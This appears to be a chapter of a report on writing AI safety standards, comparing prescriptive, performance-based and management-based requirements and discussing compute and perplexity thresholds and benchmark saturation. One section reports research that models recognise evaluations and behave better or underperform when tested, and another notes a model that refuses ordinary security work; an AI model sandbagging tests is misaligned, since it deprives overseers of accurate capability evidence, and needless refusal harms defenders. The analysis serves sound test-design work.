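The best-known contest between a standard that specified a great deal in advance and one that began small was in computer networking. In 1978 ISO started work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols that would let computers from any manufacturer exchange data. Its main rival, TCP/IP, came from a 1974 paper by Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn and later became the basis of the internet.

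OSI's designers tried to provide for every need they could imagine. They specified five transport protocols, which manage the delivery of data between computers, because they expected networks of different reliability to need different ones. The internet needed only two. Gaynor and Bradner cite later work showing that the more elaborate of these, TCP, used only about 234 machine instructions to handle a packet of data that arrived in order and without errors. Engineers therefore had little need for a separate protocol on reliable networks.

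TCP/IP began as a single protocol with a few applications, such as file transfer and remote login. In 1978, engineers began splitting it into two layers, and they later added a simpler transport protocol. Email grew in a similar way. The first internet mail specification was four pages long, a later one was 46, and the extensions that allowed attachments added more than 100. OSI's mail system, X.400, had many more features from the start, but far fewer people used it.

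The United States government supported both sides at different times. The Department of Defense adopted TCP/IP as a standard in 1980 and moved its own network to it in 1983. But the government also expected OSI to become the international standard. From August 1990, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP) required federal agencies to specify OSI when they bought new networking products, though they could apply for waivers and could buy TCP/IP as well. OSI failed to win enough users, and in 1995 the government let agencies choose TCP/IP instead.

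Gaynor and Bradner explain the result with option value. A small first version lets people find out what works before they pay for the rest. Suppose a complete standard costs developers 100 to adopt and has a 40% chance of being worth 200, but is otherwise worthless. Adopting it all at once loses 20 on average. If developers can spend 20 on a first stage that reveals whether the standard will work, and pay the other 80 only if it will, they gain 28 on average. (These figures are invented. Gaynor and Bradner give no numerical example for protocols.)

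The history fits other explanations too. Faveri and colleagues argue that the government's early adoption of TCP/IP and its purchasing power helped it win, whatever its technical merits. GOSIP complicates that account, though by 1990 TCP/IP already had many users. Faveri and colleagues also summarise the historian Andrew Russell's view that OSI was too open, because its formal, inclusive process gave participants many ways to delay and obstruct the work. If Russell is right, the same process might have delayed a smaller first version as well.

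Both sides had exceptions. Gaynor and Bradner note that one OSI protocol, IS-IS, succeeded and that Gopher, an early internet system for finding documents, failed. Bradner wrote the IETF's 1996 rules, so he was not a neutral observer.

The comparison is weaker still as evidence about safety standards. Gaynor and Bradner limit their argument to technologies that already have paying customers, because without a market nobody can choose between the alternatives. The people who would suffer from a cyberattack don't choose which hacking test a developer uses. If developers choose among several tests, they may well settle on the cheapest or easiest one. A small first version of a standard can also leave out something that is hard to add later, as the internet's early protocols did with security.

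A regulator can still copy the practice of trying things out first. It could wait to cite a hacking test until two independent laboratories have made it work. It could also choose between rival tests by how well they identify models already known to be dangerous, rather than by how many developers use them.

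## Choosing between prescribed designs, performance tests and management processes

Even if two laboratories agree on a hacking test's scores, a committee may doubt that it should require a test. It could instead require developers to install specific safeguards, or to manage the risk through a set process and record their decisions. These kinds of requirement go out of date at very different speeds. Those that last longer are generally harder to check, so the committee can't choose based on durability alone.

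### One aim in three forms

A committee could plausibly use prescribed designs, performance tests or management processes to prevent the theft of a model's weights, so this aim is useful for comparing the three. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. The requirements below are invented.

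| Form | Requirement | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Encrypt the weights, have two employees approve any copy, and let the servers that hold them send out at most 10 gigabytes a day | The settings, the approval logs, and whether one employee acting alone can make a copy |
| Performance-based | A team of professional attackers with eight weeks and $1 million must fail to obtain the weights | The team's skill and independence, what the developer let it try, and whether it got the weights |
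| Management-based | Work out who might steal the weights and how, choose protections, put a named manager in charge, and review the plan every year and after every incident | The plan, the minutes of the reviews, and whether the developer made the changes it decided on |

An auditor could check the prescriptive version in a few days, and a second auditor would probably reach the same verdict. But a developer can pass even if a cloud provider keeps an unprotected backup that the committee didn't anticipate. The details also become outdated. If the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, a thief limited to 10 gigabytes a day needs 200 days to copy them, which gives staff a good chance to notice. If developers later fit an equally capable model into 200 gigabytes, the thief needs only 20 days, and the developer still passes.

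The performance-based version handles such changes better because the attackers can try whatever works that year. But a failed attack doesn't prove much. If an attack would succeed one time in five, a single exercise would miss the problem 80% of the time, and an evaluator would need 14 independent exercises for a 95% chance of at least one success. A hired team also can't imitate a foreign intelligence agency that has years to spend.

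A management-based standard should stay useful longest, because developers will need to work out who might steal their model weights for as long as anyone wants to steal them. However, a developer could pass an audit despite making a bad decision, as long as it kept proper records. For example, it could identify an intelligence agency as a threat, decide that stopping it would cost too much, and document that decision.

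### What detail costs and when it pays

How much detail to settle in advance is an old question in law. The legal economist Louis Kaplow gave an influential answer in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, in Kaplow's sense, is a law whose details the lawmaker settles beforehand, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard is a general law, such as a ban on excessive speed, which leaves the details to whoever judges the case. (Technical standards can contain either kind of requirement.)

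Either the lawmaker works out the details of a law once, or drivers, lawyers and courts work them out again in each dispute. A detailed law therefore takes more work to write and less to apply, and it is worth the extra work when it will cover many similar cases.

Suppose a committee spends an extra $600,000 on specifying how developers must protect their model weights, and each audit then costs $20,000 less. At ten audits a year, the added detail pays for itself in three years. If the requirement stays useful for five years, the detail saves $400,000 overall, but if it lasts only two, a general requirement would have been $200,000 cheaper.

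Fast change therefore weakens the case for detailed requirements, because each version applies to fewer audits before it is rewritten. It may also make the audits less alike. But the number of audits per year matters as much as the speed of change. At 500 audits a year, the same detail would be worth writing if it stayed in use for about three weeks. Only a few companies train the most capable models, while many use AI agents, so a committee has more reason to write detailed requirements for the companies that use agents, even if it expects to rewrite them often.

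The sum leaves out the harm from theft. An out-of-date rule may let a model be stolen, and one theft could easily cost more than all the audits together. A general requirement is also risky, because a developer that has to guess what "adequate security" means may guess too low. Kaplow also pointed out that general laws become more detailed as courts decide cases. A regulator could similarly publish its first few decisions on weight security to guide later developers, but this only works if it has staff who can judge the early cases well.

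All three forms can be either detailed or general. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) gives the example of plants beside a railway. A regulator can require the railway company to stop them becoming a fire hazard, or to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both requirements specify a result, but an inspector can check the distance with a tape measure, whereas deciding whether plants are a fire hazard takes judgement.

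### The case for requiring results

Coglianese and colleagues summarised a 2002 workshop at which officials from a dozen US agencies discussed performance-based rules with researchers. The participants' main argument for these rules was that companies know their own operations and can look for the cheapest way to reach the required result. They also thought such rules could accommodate new technology and hazards in ways that prescribed designs generally can't. This flexibility is attractive for AI, where safeguards named in a standard quickly become outdated.

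The participants said, though, that performance-based rules work well when a regulator can measure the result directly, for example with a monitor in a factory chimney. Regulators can't measure a nuclear accident before it happens, so companies have to predict the result with models that depend on assumptions, such as how people react to a fire alarm. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company interprets its own predictions too favorably. Theft of model weights and most of the other harms people fear from advanced AI would also have to be predicted in this way.

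Flexible standards can also burden small firms, which may prefer to be told what to do rather than pay to find out. A prescribed design may be the better choice where the danger is high and existing technology is known to work well. Some basic security measures probably meet both conditions already. For example, a committee gains little by leaving each developer to work out that no employee should be able to copy a model's weights alone.

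Several participants thought performance-based rules were preferable in the vast majority of situations, but they had little evidence for this. Coglianese and colleagues asked the participants for systematic studies comparing performance-based and prescriptive rules, searched the academic literature and wrote to an international mailing list, but found no such studies. More than a decade later, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still described the reasons for using performance-based rules as largely theoretical. A committee that prefers such rules on principle is therefore relying on a plausible argument with less evidence than the approach's popularity suggests.

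Even an accurate test can measure too little. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese describes how US regulators required medicine containers that children couldn't open. The containers manufacturers made to comply were also hard for adults to open, so many adults left them open, which raised the risk of poisoning. Early air bags passed a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man, but put children and smaller adults in extra danger. Similarly, an AI developer could meet a limit on dangerous answers with a model that also refuses ordinary security work, depriving people who defend networks of a useful tool.

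### Leaky houses in New Zealand

New Zealand's building code is the usual example of a performance-based system that went wrong. A 1991 law replaced prescriptive building rules, and the new code took effect in January 1993. Builders could follow officially accepted designs or propose an "alternative solution" that achieved the same results.

Soon afterwards a Mediterranean style of house became popular. These houses had no eaves, and their walls were often a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene over a timber frame. From 1995 the timber was often untreated, and there was commonly no drainage cavity behind the cladding. New Zealand is much wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind drove rain into the joints, where the trapped water rotted the frames.

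Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* cites an estimate by PricewaterhouseCoopers that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes built from 1992 to 2008 had the problem. Repairs and related costs came to NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars, based on the consensus figure of 42,000 homes.

The official inquiry found that the code's clauses on moisture and durability were too vague to apply. Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002), in *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, contrast these clauses with the one on structural strength, which came with highly prescriptive accepted designs and detailed criteria for checking other designs. Inspectors moved their effort towards structure, where they could tell whether a building complied. For cladding they relied on product appraisals. According to Laxon, a journalist who published extracts from the inquiry's work, many appraisals drew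 heavily on manufacturers' claims.

New Zealand required houses to be dry but gave no one a reliable way to check this before a house was finished. An AI standard that requires "adequate protection against theft" and leaves the rest to auditors would have the same problem. The auditors would probably spend their time on the other requirements, which they could verify.

The code was only partly responsible for the leaks. Hunn and colleagues noted that companies building standard houses in large numbers, with familiar details, generally avoided leaks under the same law. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) add in *Weathertight buildings* that builders had removed the traditional defences against damp gradually, in separate decisions made for different reasons. Nobody tested how a house would perform without any of them. AI developers could easily repeat this mistake by changing a model, its tools and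 its monitoring in separate projects, each with its own approval.

It's also not certain that the reform did more harm than good. The NZ$11.3 billion is the cost of repairs, not the difference in cost between the new code and the old rules. Zuccollo and Hensen report that Layton's rough calculation reduces it to a net cost of about NZ$1.4 billion, valued in 1991. By that calculation, a productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have offset the net cost. They call that "only" 1.8%, though it isn't obviously small for a building industry. Even if the gains matched the losses for the country as a whole, the owners of rotten houses didn't share equally in them, and the government paid for part of the repairs.

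In 2004 New Zealand moved to a more conservative version of its performance-based building regulation. Mumford (2010), in *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that the rules before 1991 had allowed slow trial and error, during which the industry's institutions learned what worked. The 1991 reform let builders depart much further from familiar methods and displaced the institutions that would have learned from the results. Mumford also suggests treating new technologies as explicit experiments. For AI, a committee could let a developer use an untried safeguard on condition that it monitors and reports failures. Later committees could use those reports to write a requirement.

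### Cars that recognised the test

Regulators could measure a Volkswagen's exhaust emissions quite precisely. US law limited emissions of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful air pollutants, and let carmakers decide how to meet the limit. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during tests, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving. The software was in 11 million vehicles worldwide (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

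Volkswagen evaded the US emissions limit for about seven years. Regulators discovered the fraud only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road, according to Coglianese's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015). The company later agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over its 2.0-litre models (EPA, *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*).

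The regulators had already had a warning. In the 1990s, makers of heavy truck engines passed a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and load. On the road, the engines' computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix for responsiveness instead. Coglianese and Nash say in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the EPA sued the leading manufacturers in 1998 and that they agreed to pay $83 million, then the agency's largest enforcement settlement. American law also banned "defeat devices", so the rules already combined a performance limit with a prohibition on cheating, but they did not include a routine check of cars in ordinary use.

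The numerical limit was adequate, but the test procedure failed because it was predictable, took place in a laboratory, and could be distinguished from real driving by anything with access to the car's sensors. A committee writing an AI test should spend as much effort on making the test resemble real use as on setting the passing score.

### Models that recognise the test

AI models too can sometimes tell that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance. The same year, researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found that models misbehaved less when they were aware of being evaluated.

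People at Volkswagen wrote software to deceive a regulator, but a model may learn to treat tests differently without anybody at the developer wanting it to, so a ban on cheating wouldn't prevent it. The findings don't mean that every model hides what it can do. Much of this research is about behavior, such as whether models deceive their users, and a model that behaves better in a test won't necessarily solve fewer hacking tasks. But a committee can't assume that a model will try as hard in a test as it does in ordinary use.

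Passing a test is much less reassuring if some dangerous models recognise the test and deliberately underperform. Suppose 20% of new models are capable of dangerous hacking, every harmless model passes, and the test catches 90% of the dangerous ones. Out of 100 models, 82 pass, and two of those (about 2.4%) are dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and underperform, it catches only 45% of them. Then 91 models pass and 11 of those (about 12%) are dangerous, which is about five times the earlier share, even though the test and the pass mark haven't changed.

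The committee can't fix this with a stricter pass mark, because it doesn't know how far each model is holding back. If a model solves 26 of the 40 test tasks but could solve 34 in real use, a limit of 22 would catch it, but a model with a larger gap between test and real-world performance could still pass. The stricter limit would also fail more harmless models.

A high score is still good evidence of capability, because a model can't easily solve tasks that are beyond it. The standard could therefore require extra safeguards after a high score without treating a low score alone as permission to release. Testers can also build tasks from real work, change them between tests, and compare the results with samples of the model's work for customers. That comparison would be the closest equivalent to a road test, but it comes after release and may be too late for the worst harms.

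Security staff can cause the same problem in the weights exercise. If they know which eight weeks the attackers are scheduled for, they will read their alerts more carefully during those weeks than they normally do.

### Requiring a process

When a committee can't name a good design and can't measure the result, it can still require developers to manage the risk. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe rules that require organisations to plan towards public goals but let them decide how to reach those goals. Their cases come from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. A food processor, for example, has to identify the steps at which contamination could occur, control those steps and keep records. The approach suits industries where companies differ too much to use a single design and the regulator can't easily measure the outcome. Advanced AI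 currently meets both conditions.

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat its risks, and consider how its systems could affect people and society. The organisation must then carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, documentation and suppliers. The organisation decides which controls it needs and must justify leaving any out.

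EN 18286 is closer to a product rule. It supports the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk AI systems have a quality management system. That system has to cover product design and testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents, and who is responsible for what. ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies a good deal of freedom to set their own objectives, while EN 18286 ties the processes to legal duties that protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

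Neither document specifies how hard it must be to steal a model's weights. Two developers could hold the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if one had prepared for theft by an intelligence agency and the other for a careless contractor. The certificate shows a buyer that both developers considered how much protection the weights needed and reviewed their decisions.

Management processes can also go out of date. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) counts ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that mainly address AI systems with narrow purposes. Risk assessments traditionally start from a product's intended use, which is reasonable for software that screens job applications. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, including some its developer never imagined, so the assessment has to look well beyond the intended ones.

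There is some evidence from outside AI that management-based rules reduce harm. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear studied laws in 14 US states that required factories to plan how to prevent pollution. Among about 31,000 factories, Bennear found that those subject to the laws had larger falls in toxic releases and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Factories report these releases themselves, so some of the measured improvement could come from changes in reporting.

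The result is encouraging, but AI safety is a harder case. A factory that plans carefully may find that it is wasting expensive chemicals, and it can check each year whether its releases have fallen. Planning against theft mostly adds to an AI developer's expenses, and the developer can't tell from a year without a theft whether the plan worked. No comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001 seems to exist, so a regulator that accepts its certificates as evidence of safety is assuming something no one has shown.

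A committee can make a process harder to satisfy with paperwork by tying it to decisions. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers specify in advance which decisions a risk evaluation can lead to, such as releasing the model, strengthening its safeguards, withholding it or stopping development. They also found that risk management standards rarely include outside stress-testing, though some company frameworks do. If the weights standard required an outside attack every year and a written response to each weakness, the auditor could check whether the developer had fixed anything. The requirement would still be management-based, because it sets no pass mark, but a developer would have less room to make a bad decision and comply by documenting it well.

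### Combining the forms

Most systems of rules combine these approaches. Coglianese and colleagues describe how American regulators require a particular crash-absorbing design for passenger trains and also set how much of the impact the cars must absorb in crash tests. Another common combination is a prescribed design with an equivalence clause, which lets a company use an alternative if it demonstrates that the alternative works as well. A small developer can then follow the prescribed design while a large one tries something better. The clause also slows obsolescence, because developers can replace an old safeguard before the committee meets again. But it needs a test of equivalence and somebody competent to run it. New Zealand's alternative solutions were a clause of this kind, and Hunn and colleagues concluded that approval of cladding had in most cases become too easy.

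Insurers have their own reasons to want a mixture of these approaches. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call for prescriptive standards for AI agents, accredited auditors, and performance evaluations that help set the price of cover. They argue that past claims alone aren't enough to set that price, because the length of tasks that agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months. Their precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and insurers benefit from a checklist that makes customers easy to compare. The checklist would reduce harm only if its items prevent losses, and someone would have to keep checking that they do while agents change this quickly.

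A safety case puts more of the burden on the developer, who must present a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. To show that a model's weights are secure, a developer might argue that only 12 employees can reach them, that no single employee can copy them, and that staff would detect a slow leak before it was complete. The developer would support each claim with test results or records, and the auditor would look for false or missing claims. Safety cases suit new technology because developers can use evidence that the standards committee didn't anticipate, but they demand more expertise from the auditor than any of the other forms.

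Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A developer that has already announced a release date would be tempted to make the same assumption about its system.

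For the security of model weights, a committee could reasonably start with a short list of basic measures and allow equivalent alternatives. It could also immediately require developers to undergo a test attack by outsiders every year and act on the findings, but wait to set a pass mark until several tests had shown whether the results were meaningful.

| Form | Suits cases where | Likely failure | When to fix it |
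|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive requirement | Experts know a measure works, and many similar companies need it | Developers keep using the measure after attackers have found a way round it | Early for basic measures, later for anything tied to current models |
| Performance-based requirement | Auditors can measure the result in conditions close to real use | Companies or models do well only in the test | After trials have shown that scores predict what happens in use |
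| Management-based requirement | Companies differ, and nobody can measure the result well | Good records of bad decisions | Early, with a duty to act on the findings |
| Prescribed design with an equivalence clause | A known measure works, and better ones are likely to appear | Officials approve alternatives they can't assess | Once there is an agreed way to show equivalence |
| Management process with outside tests | Tests reveal weaknesses but can't certify safety | The developer records the weaknesses and leaves them | Early, without a pass mark at first |
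| Safety case | The system is new, the possible harm is large, and skilled reviewers are available | The developer argues towards a conclusion it has already reached | Early for what the argument must cover, later for what evidence is enough |

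## Writing numerical thresholds and test methods that will go out of date

A standard that requires a yearly test attack needs to specify which developers it covers. A company that adapts a free model for a hotel chain shouldn't have to hire professional attackers, so the committee has to set a threshold, usually a numerical one. Numbers are easy to check, but they tend to go out of date sooner than the text around them.

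### Why lawmakers chose 10^25 and 10^26

A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times as many, and imposes transparency duties on its developer.

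Both thresholds date from 2023. Larger training runs had produced more capable models for years, and no test of dangerous abilities was reliable enough to put in a law. The EU's threshold was slightly below outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, the leading model at the time. California's threshold came from a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, and was higher than the compute developers were known to have used for any model.

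The European Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, though SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

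### How fast a compute threshold drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the number needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 training operations to reach would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Such estimates are rough, so the table also shows a slower and a faster rate.

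| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |

Even the slowest of these rates is too fast for a formal committee. Suppose a committee picks a threshold to mark a fixed level of capability in the first month of an ISO project that takes 41 months. By the day of publication, the threshold would be about 40 times too high at a rate of threefold a year, and about 450 times too high at sixfold.

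Some leading models are already below California's threshold. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. This fits the estimate by Ho and colleagues but doesn't confirm the factor of six, because Anthropic gave no exact figures. Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

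Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models if used on its own, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on this threshold had left the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

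The technology investor David Sacks has the opposite worry. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported in October that he thinks a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Computing gets cheaper, so startups will later be able to afford training runs that only a few companies can afford now.

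The same compute threshold can be too low for one purpose and too high for another. A startup's model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2028 might be ordinary for its time. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, it would match a model that needed about 7 × 10^26 operations in 2026. A threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger should therefore fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover the leading developers should rise with the size of their training runs. A committee should write down which aim it had so that its successors know which way to move the number.

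### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI governance researchers, defended compute thresholds in 2024 as an initial filter, which only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, so a regulator can find out about a model before it exists, whereas testing requires a finished model. Verifying the amount of compute takes little work because it mostly requires records of which chips ran and for how long.

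This is a good defence of using compute, but a weaker one of setting the threshold at 10^26. A later check can release a harmless model that the first filter caught, but it can't find a dangerous one that the filter missed. The first filter should therefore have a low threshold and cost little to go through. Suppose a lower threshold brings in 50 more models a year, two of which need full testing. If the first check costs $20,000 per model, finding those two costs $1 million. If all 50 models each have to meet $2 million of requirements, finding them costs $100 million. Sacks's objection is much stronger in the second case.

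Verification is also easy only for someone who can see the records. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, so a regulator that relied on them would have overestimated it too.

A developer can also try to stay under the threshold. For example, it could train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model for customers. The rule has to specify whether the large model's operations count towards the smaller model's total. It also has to cover a company that buys a trained model and continues training it.

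### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

A standard could instead measure the model itself. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *pₙ*)/*n*).

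A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well.

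OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Pachocki wants developers to commit to limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. InternetUA's *Головний науковець OpenAI запропонував спільні обмеження для розвитку моделей ШІ* (2026) adds that an industry standard would specify the initial limit and the results needed to go beyond it.

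Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea eight days later in a proposal for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A standards body would have to settle these questions before it could fix a standard.

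Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
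|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found the same gap in open-weight models. Among those with equal perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall. Ivanov isn't sure this holds for the leading companies' models, but if it does, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

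Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's examples include changing the last phase of pretraining or adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by doing this, whereas a developer that wants a low capability score has to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because a single probability of zero makes the formula infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle to say whether an unusual way of splitting text into tokens is cheating or ordinary engineering.

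The third objection is that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards smaller models with more intense reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of its recent models, scores for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has a larger and stronger pretrained base. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested. The evidence also covers only four models from one company, which is too few to be conclusive.

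Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would help, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect obvious cheating to come to light and developers to improve the standard over time. They are more worried about research that developers complete but can't use while the limit applies, because capabilities could jump if somebody lifts or breaks the limit.

Each company currently measures loss on its own data, so OpenAI's 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's 0.237 for Fable 5.2 cannot be used to tell which model is better. A committee writing a shared standard would need a common text that no developer had trained on, and a way to correct for differences in how models split text into tokens.

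The other problem is predicting how long a limit would last. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.1 below GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would take four and a half years to reach at the earlier rate, but less than eight months at the later one. An unreleased OpenAI model had already covered more than a quarter of that distance in November. Some of the acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

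### How benchmarks run out

Benchmarks test finished models, so their scores include the gains from reinforcement learning, but those scores have a ceiling. When the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of its unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take specialists hours or days. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published that October. Todd had been more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, yet he had predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

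A test can't rank the best models once they solve nearly all of its problems. On a test of 300 problems, a model that solves 94% misses 18, and chance alone gives its score a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If another model scores 96%, the difference is six problems and could easily be luck. A committee that used such a test to decide which of the two models needed stronger safeguards would be choosing more or less at random.

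The highest achievable score on a test can also be below 100%. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 reached 86.4% and that GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. No legitimate score would have triggered a standard that required extra safeguards at 95%.

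An index can last longer than a single benchmark. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a statistical method that puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so testers can estimate a model's score from whichever tests it has taken. They can add harder benchmarks as models near the top scores on old ones, without restarting the scale. But an index of general capability can miss a specific danger, such as unusual hacking ability in a model that is average overall.

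### Five ways to write a number that can age

The table shows five ways of deciding which models need the yearly test attack. The clauses and their numbers are invented.

| Design | Example |
|---|---|
| Dated value | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, until 31 December 2027 |
| Indexed value | Models above 10^25 operations, a figure that falls every January by the latest published estimate of efficiency gains |
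| Rank | The ten models with the highest scores on a named index |
| Criteria joined by "or" | Models above 10^25 operations, or above a set score on a named index, or able to solve 20 of the forty hacking tasks |
| Renewed test items | Models that solve half of a set of hidden hacking tasks, which the tester replaces every six months |

An expiry date on a threshold prevents people from forgetting to update it. But if the committee fails to agree on a new threshold in time, the rule lapses, which would suit a developer that never wanted it. The committee can guard against this by setting the next value in advance. For example, the threshold could drop to 1.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations in 2028 unless members vote for something else. Developers that want a higher threshold then have a reason to reach agreement. They might also hurry to finish training before the stricter value applies,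 so it is safer to apply the value in force on the day of release. If progress speeds up, a threshold can still be wrong before it expires.

An indexed threshold changes without a vote, but any error in the series compounds. If the published estimate is sixfold a year and the true rate is threefold, the threshold will be four times too low after two years. The publisher may also change its method, run out of money or depend on companies that the rule covers. With capability indexes, small differences may mean little. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, so a threshold of 155 would leave it unclear whether the rule applied. Anthropic's version of the index isn't comparable with the public one, so a committee has to name both the publisher and the version. It also has to say what happens if the series stops.

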